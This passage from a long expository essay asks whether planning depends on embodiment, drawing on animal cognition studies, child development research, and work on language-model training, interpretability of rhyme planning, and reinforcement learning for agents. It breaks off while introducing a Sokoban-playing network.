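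Octopuses pass a comparable test. They see food behind a barrier, enter a corridor from which they can't see it, and then choose between two exits. According to *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, they succeed in about three out of four trials, compared with one in two by guessing. An octopus could succeed just by remembering which side the food was on, so this test is weaker evidence of planning than the spiders' test.

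### Food and tools for later

A detour serves a need the animal already has. Janmaat (2019), in *What animals do not do or fail to find*, uses a stricter standard for planning for the future, which requires the animal to act for a motivation it will have later. One of the best-known tests used western scrub-jays, which hide food and come back for it. In 2007 Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues shut jays in one of two compartments on alternate mornings, one that always contained breakfast and one that never did. After three mornings in each, the birds unexpectedly got a chance to store pine nuts in the evening, and they put more in the compartment without breakfast.

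The jays might have learned to store food in a place they associated with hunger. In a second experiment, each compartment offered a different kind of breakfast, and the birds tended to store in each the food it usually lacked. Hunger can't explain that, although a general tendency to spread each food around might. Even if the jays were planning, they did so only when storing food, which evolution had already equipped them to do, so the result is weak evidence of *general* planning.

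Apes do something similar with tools, though they don't need tools to survive in a zoo. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get food from an apparatus, then blocked access to the apparatus and let them choose from several objects. The apes had to leave the room for an hour. They often took a suitable tool with them and brought it back, and one animal of each species did so after a night away.

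The obvious alternative to planning is that the apes were attracted to the tool because it had led to food before. Mulcahy and Call tested this by rewarding apes for bringing back the tool when there was no apparatus to use it on, and the apes did worse. This makes learned attraction a less likely explanation, but few apes were tested.

*Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts* reports that wild chimpanzees also seem to gather tools for a particular termite nest they intend to visit, instead of routinely carrying tools or waiting until they find a nest. The researchers cautiously classify this as planning for a current need, since the chimpanzees may already have been hungry when they picked up the tools.

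### Getting up early for figs

The most convincing example from the wild is how chimpanzees time their breakfast. Janmaat and colleagues followed five females for 275 full days in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire, during three periods when fruit was scarce. They recorded where each female slept, when she left her nest and where she ate first. Monkeys, birds and squirrels quickly strip a ripe fig tree, so a chimpanzee that wants figs has reason to arrive early.

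The female chimpanzees left earlier for figs only when the fig trees were far away. They reached distant figs at about the same time as nearby ones, as if they had allowed for the journey. For other fruits, Yong reports, they left later when the trees were further away. Leaving early was risky, because leopards hunt in the forest and had recently killed one female's son. Even so, the Max Planck Society's *The early chimp gets the fig* reports that they set out before sunrise on a fifth of the mornings when they went for figs.

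Several simpler explanations fail. The chimpanzees usually couldn't see the trees from their nests. If the smell of figs had woken them, they should have left earliest when the figs were closest, but they didn't. They were not repeating a fixed route, because Janmaat never saw the same combination of sleeping tree and breakfast tree twice. Temperature, rainfall and the presence of males did not explain the pattern either.

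The females also tended to build their nests in the direction of the next morning's figs. This is weaker evidence that they planned the night before. A chimpanzee that happened to sleep on the way to a fig tree might choose that tree in the morning because of where it had slept.

Chimpanzees don't seem to plan every meal this way. Villioth, Zuberbühler and Newton-Fisher (2023) studied two communities and found that the animals mostly chose nearby food patches they had not recently visited. A short rule could produce those choices. A rule such as "leave early for distant figs" could also produce the early starts, but to follow it a chimpanzee must have a destination in mind, know roughly how far away it is and act on this while still in its nest. The early starts are therefore good evidence for planning with a map, though the study that reported them doesn't show that the females compared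 several possible breakfast sites.

### What the pressures have in common

The fig study also shows how hard it is to separate the rival accounts. The chimpanzee is looking for food, which fits the foraging account, but she has to get up early because other animals want the same figs. Dunbar's hypothesis concerns members of the same group rather than competitors from other species, but in both cases the value of an action depends on what others will do before it brings any benefit.

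Of the four ingredients, delayed consequences have the broadest support, since they occur in searching for fruit, forming alliances, hiding food and saving tools. Feedback from the animal's own actions is nearly as common. Errors with serious consequences are plausible in all these cases, but none of the experiments varied how serious the consequences were. Physical dynamics are central only to Povinelli and Cant's account, which has the least direct evidence for planning. Distance gives the chimpanzee a reason to leave before dawn because it makes the figs take longer to reach. The friction of the forest floor and the weight of her limbs affect only how she walks there.

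The evidence fits the broader idea that planning is useful when an animal's choices have delayed results, so it doesn't show that the physical world in particular is the source of planning. This idea is close to the suggestion by Richens and colleagues that pursuing many-step goals might be enough to produce planning. But the evidence doesn't rule out a special role for the physical world, since every species in these comparisons has a body.

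## Whether an individual must move in order to learn to plan

Members of the same species can differ greatly in what their bodies do. Some people, for example, never crawl, walk or lift an arm. Whether they learn to plan matters a great deal for one version of the claim about embodiment but hardly at all for another.

The evolutionary version of the claim is that acting in the world shaped the brains of a species over many generations. The developmental version is that each individual has to act while growing up, or the ability to plan will not form. Either could be true without the other, though people often confuse them. For example, newborn babies suck without practice because their ancestors had to feed, whereas everyone needs practice to learn to read, even though writing is too recent to have shaped the brain much.

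A goat raised in a cart that its owner pushes along the gully and the ridge every day would see both routes to the water but never walk either. If the developmental version is right, the goat should be lost at the rockfall even after its owner lets it out.

### Kittens on a carousel

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment on ten pairs of kittens, which they raised mostly in the dark and put on a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair walked around in a harness. The other rode in a small basket, and a linkage made it turn as its partner turned. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw by moving.

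Held and Hein then put the kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one side and a deep drop under the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, while those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

In a study reported in 1970, Hein and colleagues tested whether riding had just made the kittens sluggish. They used kittens that saw through one eye while walking and through the other while riding. Each kitten avoided the deep side and put out its legs to meet an approaching surface when it used the eye it had walked with, but failed both tests when it used the other. In another experiment, kittens that rode first and walked later learned to put out their legs, but needed more hours of practice than kittens that had always walked.

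Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the riders had failed because they were bored. Walk's team gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by raising their heads to press a switch. Kittens that were more attentive to their surroundings learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one without having walked. Attention might explain the one-eye results too, since a kitten may watch less carefully when riding. But the kittens with the toy cars also moved their heads a lot, which changed what they saw, so they were not really passive.

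Hein later proposed that eye movements provide an innate link on which all visually guided movement depends. If so, even a kitten in a basket gets some feedback from its own actions, as long as it can look around.

Held found that adults wearing prisms that shifted their view adapted when they walked around but not when someone pushed them in a wheelchair. Several laboratories then found that people could adapt without moving themselves, and by the late 1970s most researchers thought that active movement helped but was not essential.

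Even taken at face value, the kitten experiment is weak evidence about planning, because a kitten can avoid a visible drop by reflex, without comparing routes. The kittens that were carried lacked a working connection between what they saw and where they put their feet, which is closer to lacking a forward model than to lacking a map.

### Babies who have just begun to crawl

Babies start to crawl at different ages, so researchers can compare crawlers with non-crawlers of the same age. Many of these studies, including work by Joseph Campos and colleagues, use a hiding game. An adult hides a toy several times in place A, and the baby finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the baby watches. Until they are about a year old, babies who have to wait before searching usually go back to A. Habit seems to override what they have just seen.

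Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière (2014) review this research in *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition*. At eight and a half months, babies who could crawl and babies who had moved around in a baby-walker both did better at the game than babies who had never moved around by themselves. The walker result makes it less likely that early crawlers do well only because they are ahead in everything, but parents decide who gets a walker, and families who use walkers may differ in other ways. The amount of practice also seems to matter, since in a study of babies aged seven and a half months, those with less than four weeks' experience of moving around did no better than those with none.

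Babies who can crawl also do better at some tasks that involve no searching. Nine-month-olds who could crawl looked longer at the mirror image of an object they had seen than at the object itself, which suggests that they had mentally rotated the object and noticed the difference. Nine-month-olds who could not crawl looked at both for equally long.

However, in a study where babies had to find toys in a large space, new walkers did as badly as new crawlers, even though the walkers had presumably crawled before. The study could not fully separate the effects of experience and age. Still, if crawling had given the walkers a general ability to reason about space, they should not have lost it when they started walking.

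The long-term results conflict. One study found that people who had started moving around earlier had better visual and spatial memory well into adulthood. In Oudgenoeg-Paz's research, the age at which children started moving around did not predict their spatial memory at four and six, but how much they explored did. Exploring included playing with blocks and nesting cups, which a child can do sitting down. So crawling may help because it gives babies more to explore, and if so, other ways of exploring might substitute for it.

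### Children who never crawled

Spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) is an inherited disease that destroys nerve cells in the spinal cord that control muscles. Without treatment, children with type 2 can sit but never crawl or walk. James Rivière and colleagues compared such children with healthy children of the same age in three studies. None of the children with SMA had ever driven a powered wheelchair, so they had never travelled anywhere under their own control.

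In the first study, 12 children with an average age of 30 months watched an adult hide a toy under one of several cups on a tray. The adult turned the tray halfway round before letting them search, so the children could not find the toy just by remembering which side it had been on. They did as well as the healthy children.

The second study used three hiding places and moved the toy while it was out of sight. According to *The C-not-B error* (Rivière and Lécuyer, 2003), 14 children with SMA searched correctly, while 14 healthy children tended to go to the last hiding place. The healthy children did much better when the researchers made them wait before answering, which suggests they had failed because they grabbed too soon. The result shows that the children with SMA could follow a hidden object without ever having crawled after one, but not that they reason better about space than healthy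 children.

The third study, *Early locomotion and the development of spatial language* (Rivière, Lécuyer and Hickmann, 2009), tested 12 children with SMA and 12 without on words for spatial relations. Both groups understood the words equally well. The children with SMA were better at producing "in front of" and "behind", which are among the hardest for young children to learn.

These samples are too small to rule out a moderate disadvantage. But the children who had never moved around did not do much worse than the others, which suggests that children can come to understand space without moving around.

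*Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (Polido, Miranda and colleagues, 2019) reviews a larger study by von Gontard and colleagues that tested reasoning. They gave standard intelligence tests to 96 patients aged 6 to 18, of whom 76 had type 1 or type 2. The tests included Raven's matrices, in which a person works out the missing piece of a pattern. The patients had normal intelligence, with no difference between the three types, and the adolescents scored higher than the healthy comparison group. However, 128 of the 261 patients on the researchers' original list had died, most of whom had type 1, so the most severely affected children are largely missing from the study.

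Without treatment, children with type 1 never learn to sit, and they have done worse in other studies. In an experiment by Polido and colleagues, 12 of them, aged three to nine, matched pairs of pictures or symbols by looking at the right answer for two seconds. They did as well as healthy children on the easiest task but were slower and less accurate on the three harder ones. Some may simply have been unused to answering with their eyes.

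New drugs now allow many children with type 1 to survive and gain strength. Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gross Motor Function*, assessed 32 treated children between 18 and 30 months old. Their median cognitive score was 85, against a norm of 100, and 14 scored below the normal range. Children with better control of their hands had higher cognitive scores (a correlation of 0.65). This remained true after the researchers controlled for overall motor ability, which was not significantly linked to cognition.

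This is the best evidence here for the developmental version, but it is only a correlation, and it points to handling objects rather than travelling. Biagi and colleagues acknowledge that severe disease might impair both the hands and cognition, and that some of the cognitive tasks require a child to reach for or handle things. A more informative study would compare children with equally severe disease who had different amounts of help handling objects.

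### Predicting an arm you don't have

Crawling is only one kind of action. Some theories hold that we understand what other people do by covertly imitating it in our own motor system, much as Hesslow thinks we imagine an action by starting it and suppressing the movement. If these theories are right, people born without arms should have trouble understanding what others do with theirs.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested five people born with absent or severely shortened arms. Across eight experiments, the participants could recognise, predict and remember arm movements as efficiently as other people, though individuals varied. People tend to see a moving arm slightly ahead of its real position, but not if the next position would be awkward for a real arm. The participants showed the same pattern, so they had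 somehow learned the limits of joints they had never used.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza later tested three more people and partly changed their minds. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), they compared all eight with 27 people who had typical arms. Participants watched longer and longer clips of an actress miming actions, such as playing the guitar, until they could say what she was doing. The eight did not need longer clips than the others.

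The eight participants without typical arms had more trouble recognising arm actions when the videos showed the actor only as 12 moving dots. The seven who had legs recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions, compared with 14 for people with typical arms. On actions that did not depend on the arms, such as walking backwards, they scored 18, compared with 17. The eighth participant, who had neither typical arms nor legs, did worse on both kinds. When an actor mimed the same arm actions in ordinary video, all eight recognised nearly every one. Experience of making a movement therefore seems to help people recognise it when the view is poor, but they can do without it when the view is good.

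People born without arms might compensate by developing unusually good visual skills, while everyone else relies on imitation. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* raises the same possibility about people born with facial paralysis, and takes its results to prove only that vision alone *can* be enough. Even this limited conclusion counts against the developmental claim that an individual must move in order to learn.

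The results also bear on world models. Predicting where someone's arm will go next, or what the movement will achieve, requires knowing something about the consequences of an action, and these people learned this for actions they could not perform. But predicting one movement is very different from choosing a sequence of them, and these people perform many other actions. Some had working hands attached near the shoulder, and people without hands often grasp things with their feet. *Evidence for an effector-independent action system from people born without hands* (Liu, Vannuscorps and colleagues, 2020) found that parts of the brain's motor system respond to the type of action, whichever body part performs it. Someone who has only ever grasped with a foot may therefore know a good deal about grasping.

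### Acting through other people

Children with type 2 SMA are also active. They choose where to look, can reach for a nearby cup, and talk. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière describe them as skilled at getting their caregivers to do things for them. If a child says that the teddy is behind the box and her father finds nothing there, she can send him to look under the bed. Her words change what she sees next, after a delay. These children may master "in front of" and "behind" so early because they have more use for the words when directing others.

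These children still get feedback and face delayed consequences. The main thing they lack is experience of moving a body through space, with its momentum and balance. Adults protect both them and other toddlers from serious mistakes, so comparing the two groups doesn't show how such mistakes affect learning. The evidence counts against the idea that a child must travel under its own power to understand space, but a child may still need to be able to influence the world and see what happens.

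That second idea would be very hard to test in people, because a person who had never controlled anything, even their gaze, would have no way to answer a question.

None of these studies tested planning directly, either. Finding a toy on a rotated tray requires memory and some spatial reasoning, but not a comparison of routes. A better test would let a child who can't walk watch a helper take several paths through a room. The experimenter would block one path and name a new goal, and the child would then have to direct the helper. The first attempt would be the most informative, as with the goat at the rockfall.

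### What ancestors pass on

Such a test could not show whether planning evolved because animals act, since even a child who has never walked inherits a brain from ancestors who did. Genes can't encode a map of a particular valley, but they can give a child a hippocampus that readily learns maps and an expectation that actions have consequences. The children's success may depend heavily on this inheritance, on watching and talking, or on both. Researchers cannot compare them with children who lack the inheritance, because every child has it.

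The same distinction applies to an artificial system that starts from records of what other agents did or wrote. People born without arms show that a learner can predict the results of actions it has never performed, so a lack of personal experience does not rule out a useful world model. But they do not show that records alone are enough, because they started with brains that natural selection had shaped through the successes and failures of animals that acted, and they went on acting in whatever ways they could.

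Genes build the machinery for learning and choosing, whereas inherited records contain only some of what that machinery produced, such as the route someone took and perhaps their reasons for taking it. A system that starts from records has to develop its own machinery for planning during training, and training favours this only if planning helps the system predict or copy what the records contain.

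## What predicting text demands and what it leaves out

A language model starts from records of this kind, including expedition diaries, chess commentaries and laboratory reports.

### Guessing the next word

Suppose a model is learning to predict the sentence "The goat found the gully blocked, so it climbed the ridge". At each position, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, using only the tokens that come before. Its loss is its average surprise at the real text:

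L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and xₜ is the token at position t. If the model gave "blocked" a probability of 0.25, that word adds 2 bits to the sum. A probability of 0.5 would add 1 bit, and 0.01 would add 6.6. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's internal settings in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and moves on to more text.

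During training, a language model's predictions don't change the text it is given next. If the next word in the text is "blocked" and the model gave most of its probability to "empty", it still predicts the following word from the text with "blocked" in it. Researchers call this teacher forcing.

Text prediction gives the model no feedback from its own actions. A bad guess only adds a few bits of loss and never stops the model from predicting the rest of the text. The model is exposed to momentum and gravity only through descriptions.

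Delayed consequences are harder to classify. During training, a model's prediction doesn't affect the text that follows, but the computation behind it can help with later predictions. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, later positions can use the internal state computed at earlier ones. Training lowers the total loss across all positions, so it can favour computing something at one word because it helps predict another word twenty positions later. Training can therefore lead a model to prepare for later text, but it doesn't reward the model for influencing that text.

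### Thinking without senses, learning without trying

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers text prediction a dead end for machines that plan. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems that learn a world model and plan with it. He argues that text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching and handling things. He expects machines to learn a great deal just by watching, so part of his objection is to text rather than to passive learning.

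In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to relying on human data of any kind. Both are leading researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They accept that a system can reproduce many human abilities by imitating people, but doubt that it can go far beyond them this way. They suggest that a system trained on human thinking from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. People moved past such ideas by testing them against the world, and a system that can't do this risks becoming "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". In a talk covered by Physics World, Silver similarly argued that supplying human knowledge doesn't explain how AI can learn to solve problems for itself.

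Silver and Sutton's main example, the mathematics program AlphaProof, has no body. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs, then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks each step. It got feedback on its own actions from an environment without friction or danger. If they are right, text prediction lacks interaction, which a computer can supply.

By contrast, the philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023) that there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks without being able to sense anything. If so, a language model's lack of senses doesn't prove that it can't think. This argument is about what is possible, and it leaves open whether predicting text would ever produce such a thinker.

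Chalmers and Silver and Sutton could all be right, because a system might be able to reason without senses and still discover little until it can try things out. The more pressing question for planning is what happens when a system that learned only from records begins to act.

### When small mistakes add up

Imitation learning means training a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose a robot learns to walk the ridge path by copying recordings of an experienced goat. In places like those recorded, it takes a wrong step with probability ε = 0.001. But the goat never left the path, so the recordings don't show how to get back to it. Once the robot strays from the path, it may stay off it for the rest of the walk.

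Suppose the walk lasts T = 100 steps. A 2010 result by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell implies that an imitator will spend, on average, up to εT² more steps off the path than the expert, which is 10 here. If the robot stays lost after its first mistake, it spends about 4.9 steps off the path on average, because it is usually partway along when it strays. For a 200-step walk, the average is about 19, nearly four times as many.

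Interactive correction can prevent most of this damage. The robot walks by itself, and an expert tells it what to do wherever it ends up, so it also learns how to return to the path. If the robot then loses only one step per mistake, it loses about εT steps on average, or 0.1. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon turned this idea into the DAgger algorithm in 2011. The method depends on mistakes being reversible, since later advice can't help a robot that has walked off a ledge.

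LeCun has used a related argument against language models. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this probability is about 37 per cent.

The weak point in this argument is the word "irretrievably". The goat's recordings contain no recoveries, but people's writing contains many. Programmers describe bugs they introduced and then fixed, and mathematicians explain why their first attempt at a proof failed, so a model trained on such text has examples of getting back on course. Dylan Foster and colleagues also proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, imitation with the kind of loss used in text prediction can avoid the quadratic growth. The εT² figure is therefore a worst case and a poor forecast for language models in particular.

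### Mistaking a choice for a clue

An imitator can go wrong even if it copies the expert's choices perfectly. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always finds it, opening each box half the time. The records show only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

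A model trained on these records learns that each box is chosen with probability 0.5 and that a prize always follows. Both predictions are correct as long as the expert is choosing. But if the model chooses, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half.

The expert's choice is a clue to where the prize is, because the prize's location determined the choice. The model's own choice tells it nothing. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion. To avoid it, a system has to treat its own action as an intervention, written do(a), which leaves its estimate of the prize's location unchanged:

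P(prize in box 1 | the expert opens box 1) = 1

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = ½

Experience does not necessarily correct the error. In another of the paper's examples, one of five levers pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which lever is best and pulls it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the imitator pulls lever 3 and gets nothing.

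After a failed pull of lever 3, the model should lower its probability that lever 3 is the best, since a failure is three times less likely when lever 3 is the best than when it isn't. But if the model treats its own pull as the expert's, it also counts the pull as evidence, and an expert is six times as likely to pull lever 3 when it is the best. Multiplying the two factors doubles the odds in favour of lever 3, and each further failure doubles them again.

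| Failed pulls of lever 3 | Probability that it is the best, if own pulls count as evidence | Probability that it is the best, if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |

Ortega and colleagues published three runs of 20 pulls for each method. The self-deluding imitator settled on a wrong lever in two of its three runs, while the imitator that treated its pulls as interventions ended up favouring the best lever in all three.

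Brains have to solve a similar problem, and Ortega and colleagues compare the intervention to the efference copy of a motor command. But during training on text prediction, someone else wrote every token, so the model has no chance to learn to tell its own words from other people's. When it later writes an answer, its own sentences become part of the text it continues from. If it has guessed that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, it may treat the guess as information about the menu.

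More records won't solve the problem if they leave out what the expert knew. An expert can solve it by correcting the system's choices during training. The problem also shrinks if the system can observe the hidden facts, as it could if the boxes were glass. So it matters a lot whether the records show how the expert learned what to do.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Many texts, such as laboratory reports, describe what people didn't know, what they tried and what they concluded. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that the results in such texts still come from experiments, even if a model only reads about them. They tested whether a system could learn to experiment just by imitating an expert.

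Their simplest world contained five variables, A to E, some of which affected others. The connections changed in every episode. The expert first set each variable in turn and watched what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. A neural network learned from recordings to predict the expert's actions, without acting during training.

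D never affected E in the training episodes, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in new worlds where D was the strongest influence on E. It ran its own experiments, found the link and used it, earning close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's method better than they matched any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value. In a version with ten variables, five of which mattered at a time, it also experimented correctly on combinations that were missing from the training data.

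This is strong evidence that a passive learner can acquire a strategy for situations it has never seen. The learner succeeded only if it could intervene in the new world at test time, and observation alone was not enough. The training data also avoided the problem in the two-box example, because the expert started out ignorant of the connections and found them by experiment, so its choices did not depend on secret knowledge.

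Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In a game described in words, it had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. Four worked examples covered two of these properties, and the model then had to discover that the third mattered. It could do this only when the examples included explanations and reasoning.

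Both tasks are easy planning problems. The worlds are small, and the network copies the order of the experiments from the expert. It reaches the goal with a single well-chosen action, whereas the goat at the rockfall has to choose a whole sequence of actions.

### Finding a route from examples

Teacher forcing, which trains a model to predict each step from the correct earlier steps, makes sequences harder to learn than they appear. Suppose five paths lead away from a junction and never meet, and only one goes to water. A model receives the map as a list of links and has to write out the route to water. The first step is difficult because the model has to trace the paths to know which one to take. But when it predicts the second step during training, it is given the correct first step and can just look up the next link. It can therefore get nearly every step right without learning to look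 ahead, and fail only at the junction, where guessing among the five paths gives a loss of 2.3 bits. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan tested networks on star-shaped maps like this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), and found that they learned to follow paths but chose the first step at random.

The failure is not universal. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on maps with two correct routes and one false one. With next-token training, the models got 92 per cent of routes right when there were two stops between start and goal, but only 60 per cent when there were four. In the paper's example map, all three routes leave from the start, so a model that guessed the first step and then followed links would be right about two thirds of the time. Only the score on the shorter routes beats that. Training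 the models to predict several coming tokens at once raised the score on the longer routes to 85 per cent but slightly lowered it on the shorter ones.

They also examined what the networks had computed before writing the first step. On the shorter routes, the networks' internal state carried more information about the second stop than about the first, as if they had worked backwards from the goal. It also carried 7.6 times as much information about the correct route the networks did not choose as about the false route. On the longer routes, this ratio was only 1.45.

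These measurements show what information was present, but not whether the network used it. The start and the goal were the same in every map, so the networks never had to handle a new goal. Still, next-token training can evidently produce some lookahead when the task requires it. On sentences from an artificial grammar, where neighbouring words matter most, the information about upcoming choices fell to about a fifth within ten tokens.

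### Writing towards a rhyme

Predicting ordinary text rarely requires planning a route, but a rhyming couplet limits how its second line can end. A model could improvise until the last word and then search for a rhyme, or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the second method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. They trained another network to break the model's internal activity into 30 million "features", many of which correspond to recognisable words or ideas. Given a first line about someone who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

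When the researchers then suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, they inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended with that word 70 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the model was writing towards a chosen word, since the change affected the earlier words in the line as well as the last one.

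However, they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either their method missed some of these features, or the model doesn't always plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku had received further training after text prediction, so the result does not show that predicting text was enough to produce planning.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on that point because it includes models with no such further training. The researchers tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To push a model from one rhyme to another, they took the average difference in internal activity between first lines with the two endings and added it to the model's own activity. This changed the rhyme in every model, and also changed earlier words in the line. When they removed the first line and the last word and asked the model to complete what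 was left, it produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. The models were therefore preparing for the rhyme to some extent, and those with further training did so more strongly.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reached a more cautious conclusion about the Qwen-3 family. They counted something as a plan only if it caused the model to write a particular later word and to choose earlier words that fit it. The largest model they analysed internally, with 14 billion parameters, usually met both conditions when the plan was very short. Asked what to call someone who handles financial records, it wrote "an" because features for "accountant" were already active, whereas the smallest models always wrote "a".

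Couplets gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen could often switch the larger models to a new rhyme, but the words before it fit no better than the original words did. The models prepared little for the rhyme at the start of the second line, and attended to the first line's ending near the end of the second. Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen models but measured preparation differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

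Both findings fit a model that looks up the rhyme as it goes along, since changing such a model's record of the first line's last word would change the rhyme even without a plan. A plan stored at the line break, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, would be stronger evidence of planning. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could predict the coming rhyme from the model's internal state at the line break, most clearly in the larger open models. To test whether the models use this information, they replaced that state with one from a poem that had a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect on Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters or Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion.

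Size alone therefore doesn't determine where a model keeps the rhyme. Ma and Rui found traces of it at the line break even in a Gemma-3 model with 1 billion parameters, but there is no evidence that such small models use it there. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) studied four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing the whole internal state at the line break switched the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. When he inserted a rhyme word there, the model nearly always wrote it as the first word of the new line.

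The rhyme in these couplets lies about eight tokens ahead. Ma and Rui found that in ordinary prose, a simple decoder predicting the eighth token ahead from a model's internal state did no better than one that used only how common each word was. This rules out a general tendency to fix exact words far in advance, but a model could still represent roughly where a paragraph is heading.

Researchers may have studied rhyme so much because these methods reveal little else. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports a search for plans in other tasks, but code and cooking did not produce the distinct groups of features that rhymes do. Models might still plan in those areas in ways this method can't detect. None of these experiments examined the leading models of 2026, and look-ahead generally increased with size among the models they did examine.

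Even the clearest case is a modest form of planning. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more than one candidate goal and a way to choose words that led to the one selected. Nobody has shown that the model works out two whole lines in advance and picks the better one. The evidence is similar for the rats on the raised platforms, whose brain activity pointed towards a remembered goal but didn't show a comparison of routes.

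### Plans on paper

A language model can also plan in writing. It does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't search an unlimited number of routes before choosing the next word. But it can write down one route, find that it crosses the rockfall and write down another, using what it has already written at each step. Silver and Sutton note that a model can in principle carry out any algorithm this way, though they doubt that human language is the best medium for it.

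Text prediction gives a model many examples of written plans, but puts little pressure on it to make plans that work. When a writer reports that the second route was better, the model only has to assign those words a high probability. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan in the same way. A model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still receives "an" from the text, and continues as if it had planned for "accountant". They expect more pressure to plan when a model has to continue from its own wrong word and is rewarded only at the end.

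## Reinforcement learning in digital environments

Reinforcement learning supplies this kind of pressure, and agentic reinforcement learning applies it to language models on tasks with many steps, such as shopping on a website or repairing a program. A language model can only produce text, so it needs a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes this as a program that passes the model's commands to a browser or other tool and returns the results.

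### Two successes in eight attempts

Suppose a model has to buy a red jacket for under £50 in a simulated web shop. It reads the home page and writes a command to search for red jackets. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model writes its next command. Ten steps later it buys something and gets its only reward, which a checking program sets to 1 if the purchase fits the request and 0 if it doesn't.

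The model attempts the same task several times from the same starting point. Its attempts differ because it chooses its words partly at random. A common method called GRPO then compares the attempts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, give the formula for the "advantage" of attempt i, which earned reward Rᵢ:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. The training program then adjusts the model to lower a loss, which Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, write in this general form:

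L = −E[Σ Aₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ)]

The term π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the model gives to command aₜ after the history hₜ. Lowering the loss makes the commands in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. In basic GRPO, every step of an attempt shares the same advantage, so a pointless detour on the way to the right jacket also becomes more likely. Over thousands of tasks this mostly averages out, because useful commands occur more often in successes.

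If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that task. The method can therefore only strengthen behavior the model already produces at least occasionally.

Two of the four ingredients of embodiment are fully present. The model gets feedback from its own actions, since each page depends on its last command, and the consequences are delayed, since a bad search can spoil a purchase ten steps later. Errors with lasting consequences are only partly present, because a purchase may be final within one attempt, but the money is restored before the next. Physical dynamics are missing, and the page stays the same while the model computes its next command.

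### A box pushed into a corner

The clearest evidence that such a loop can produce planning comes from a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and has never processed language. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner that isn't a target makes the puzzle unsolvable. Even a push that looks helpful can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves before the player gets stuck.

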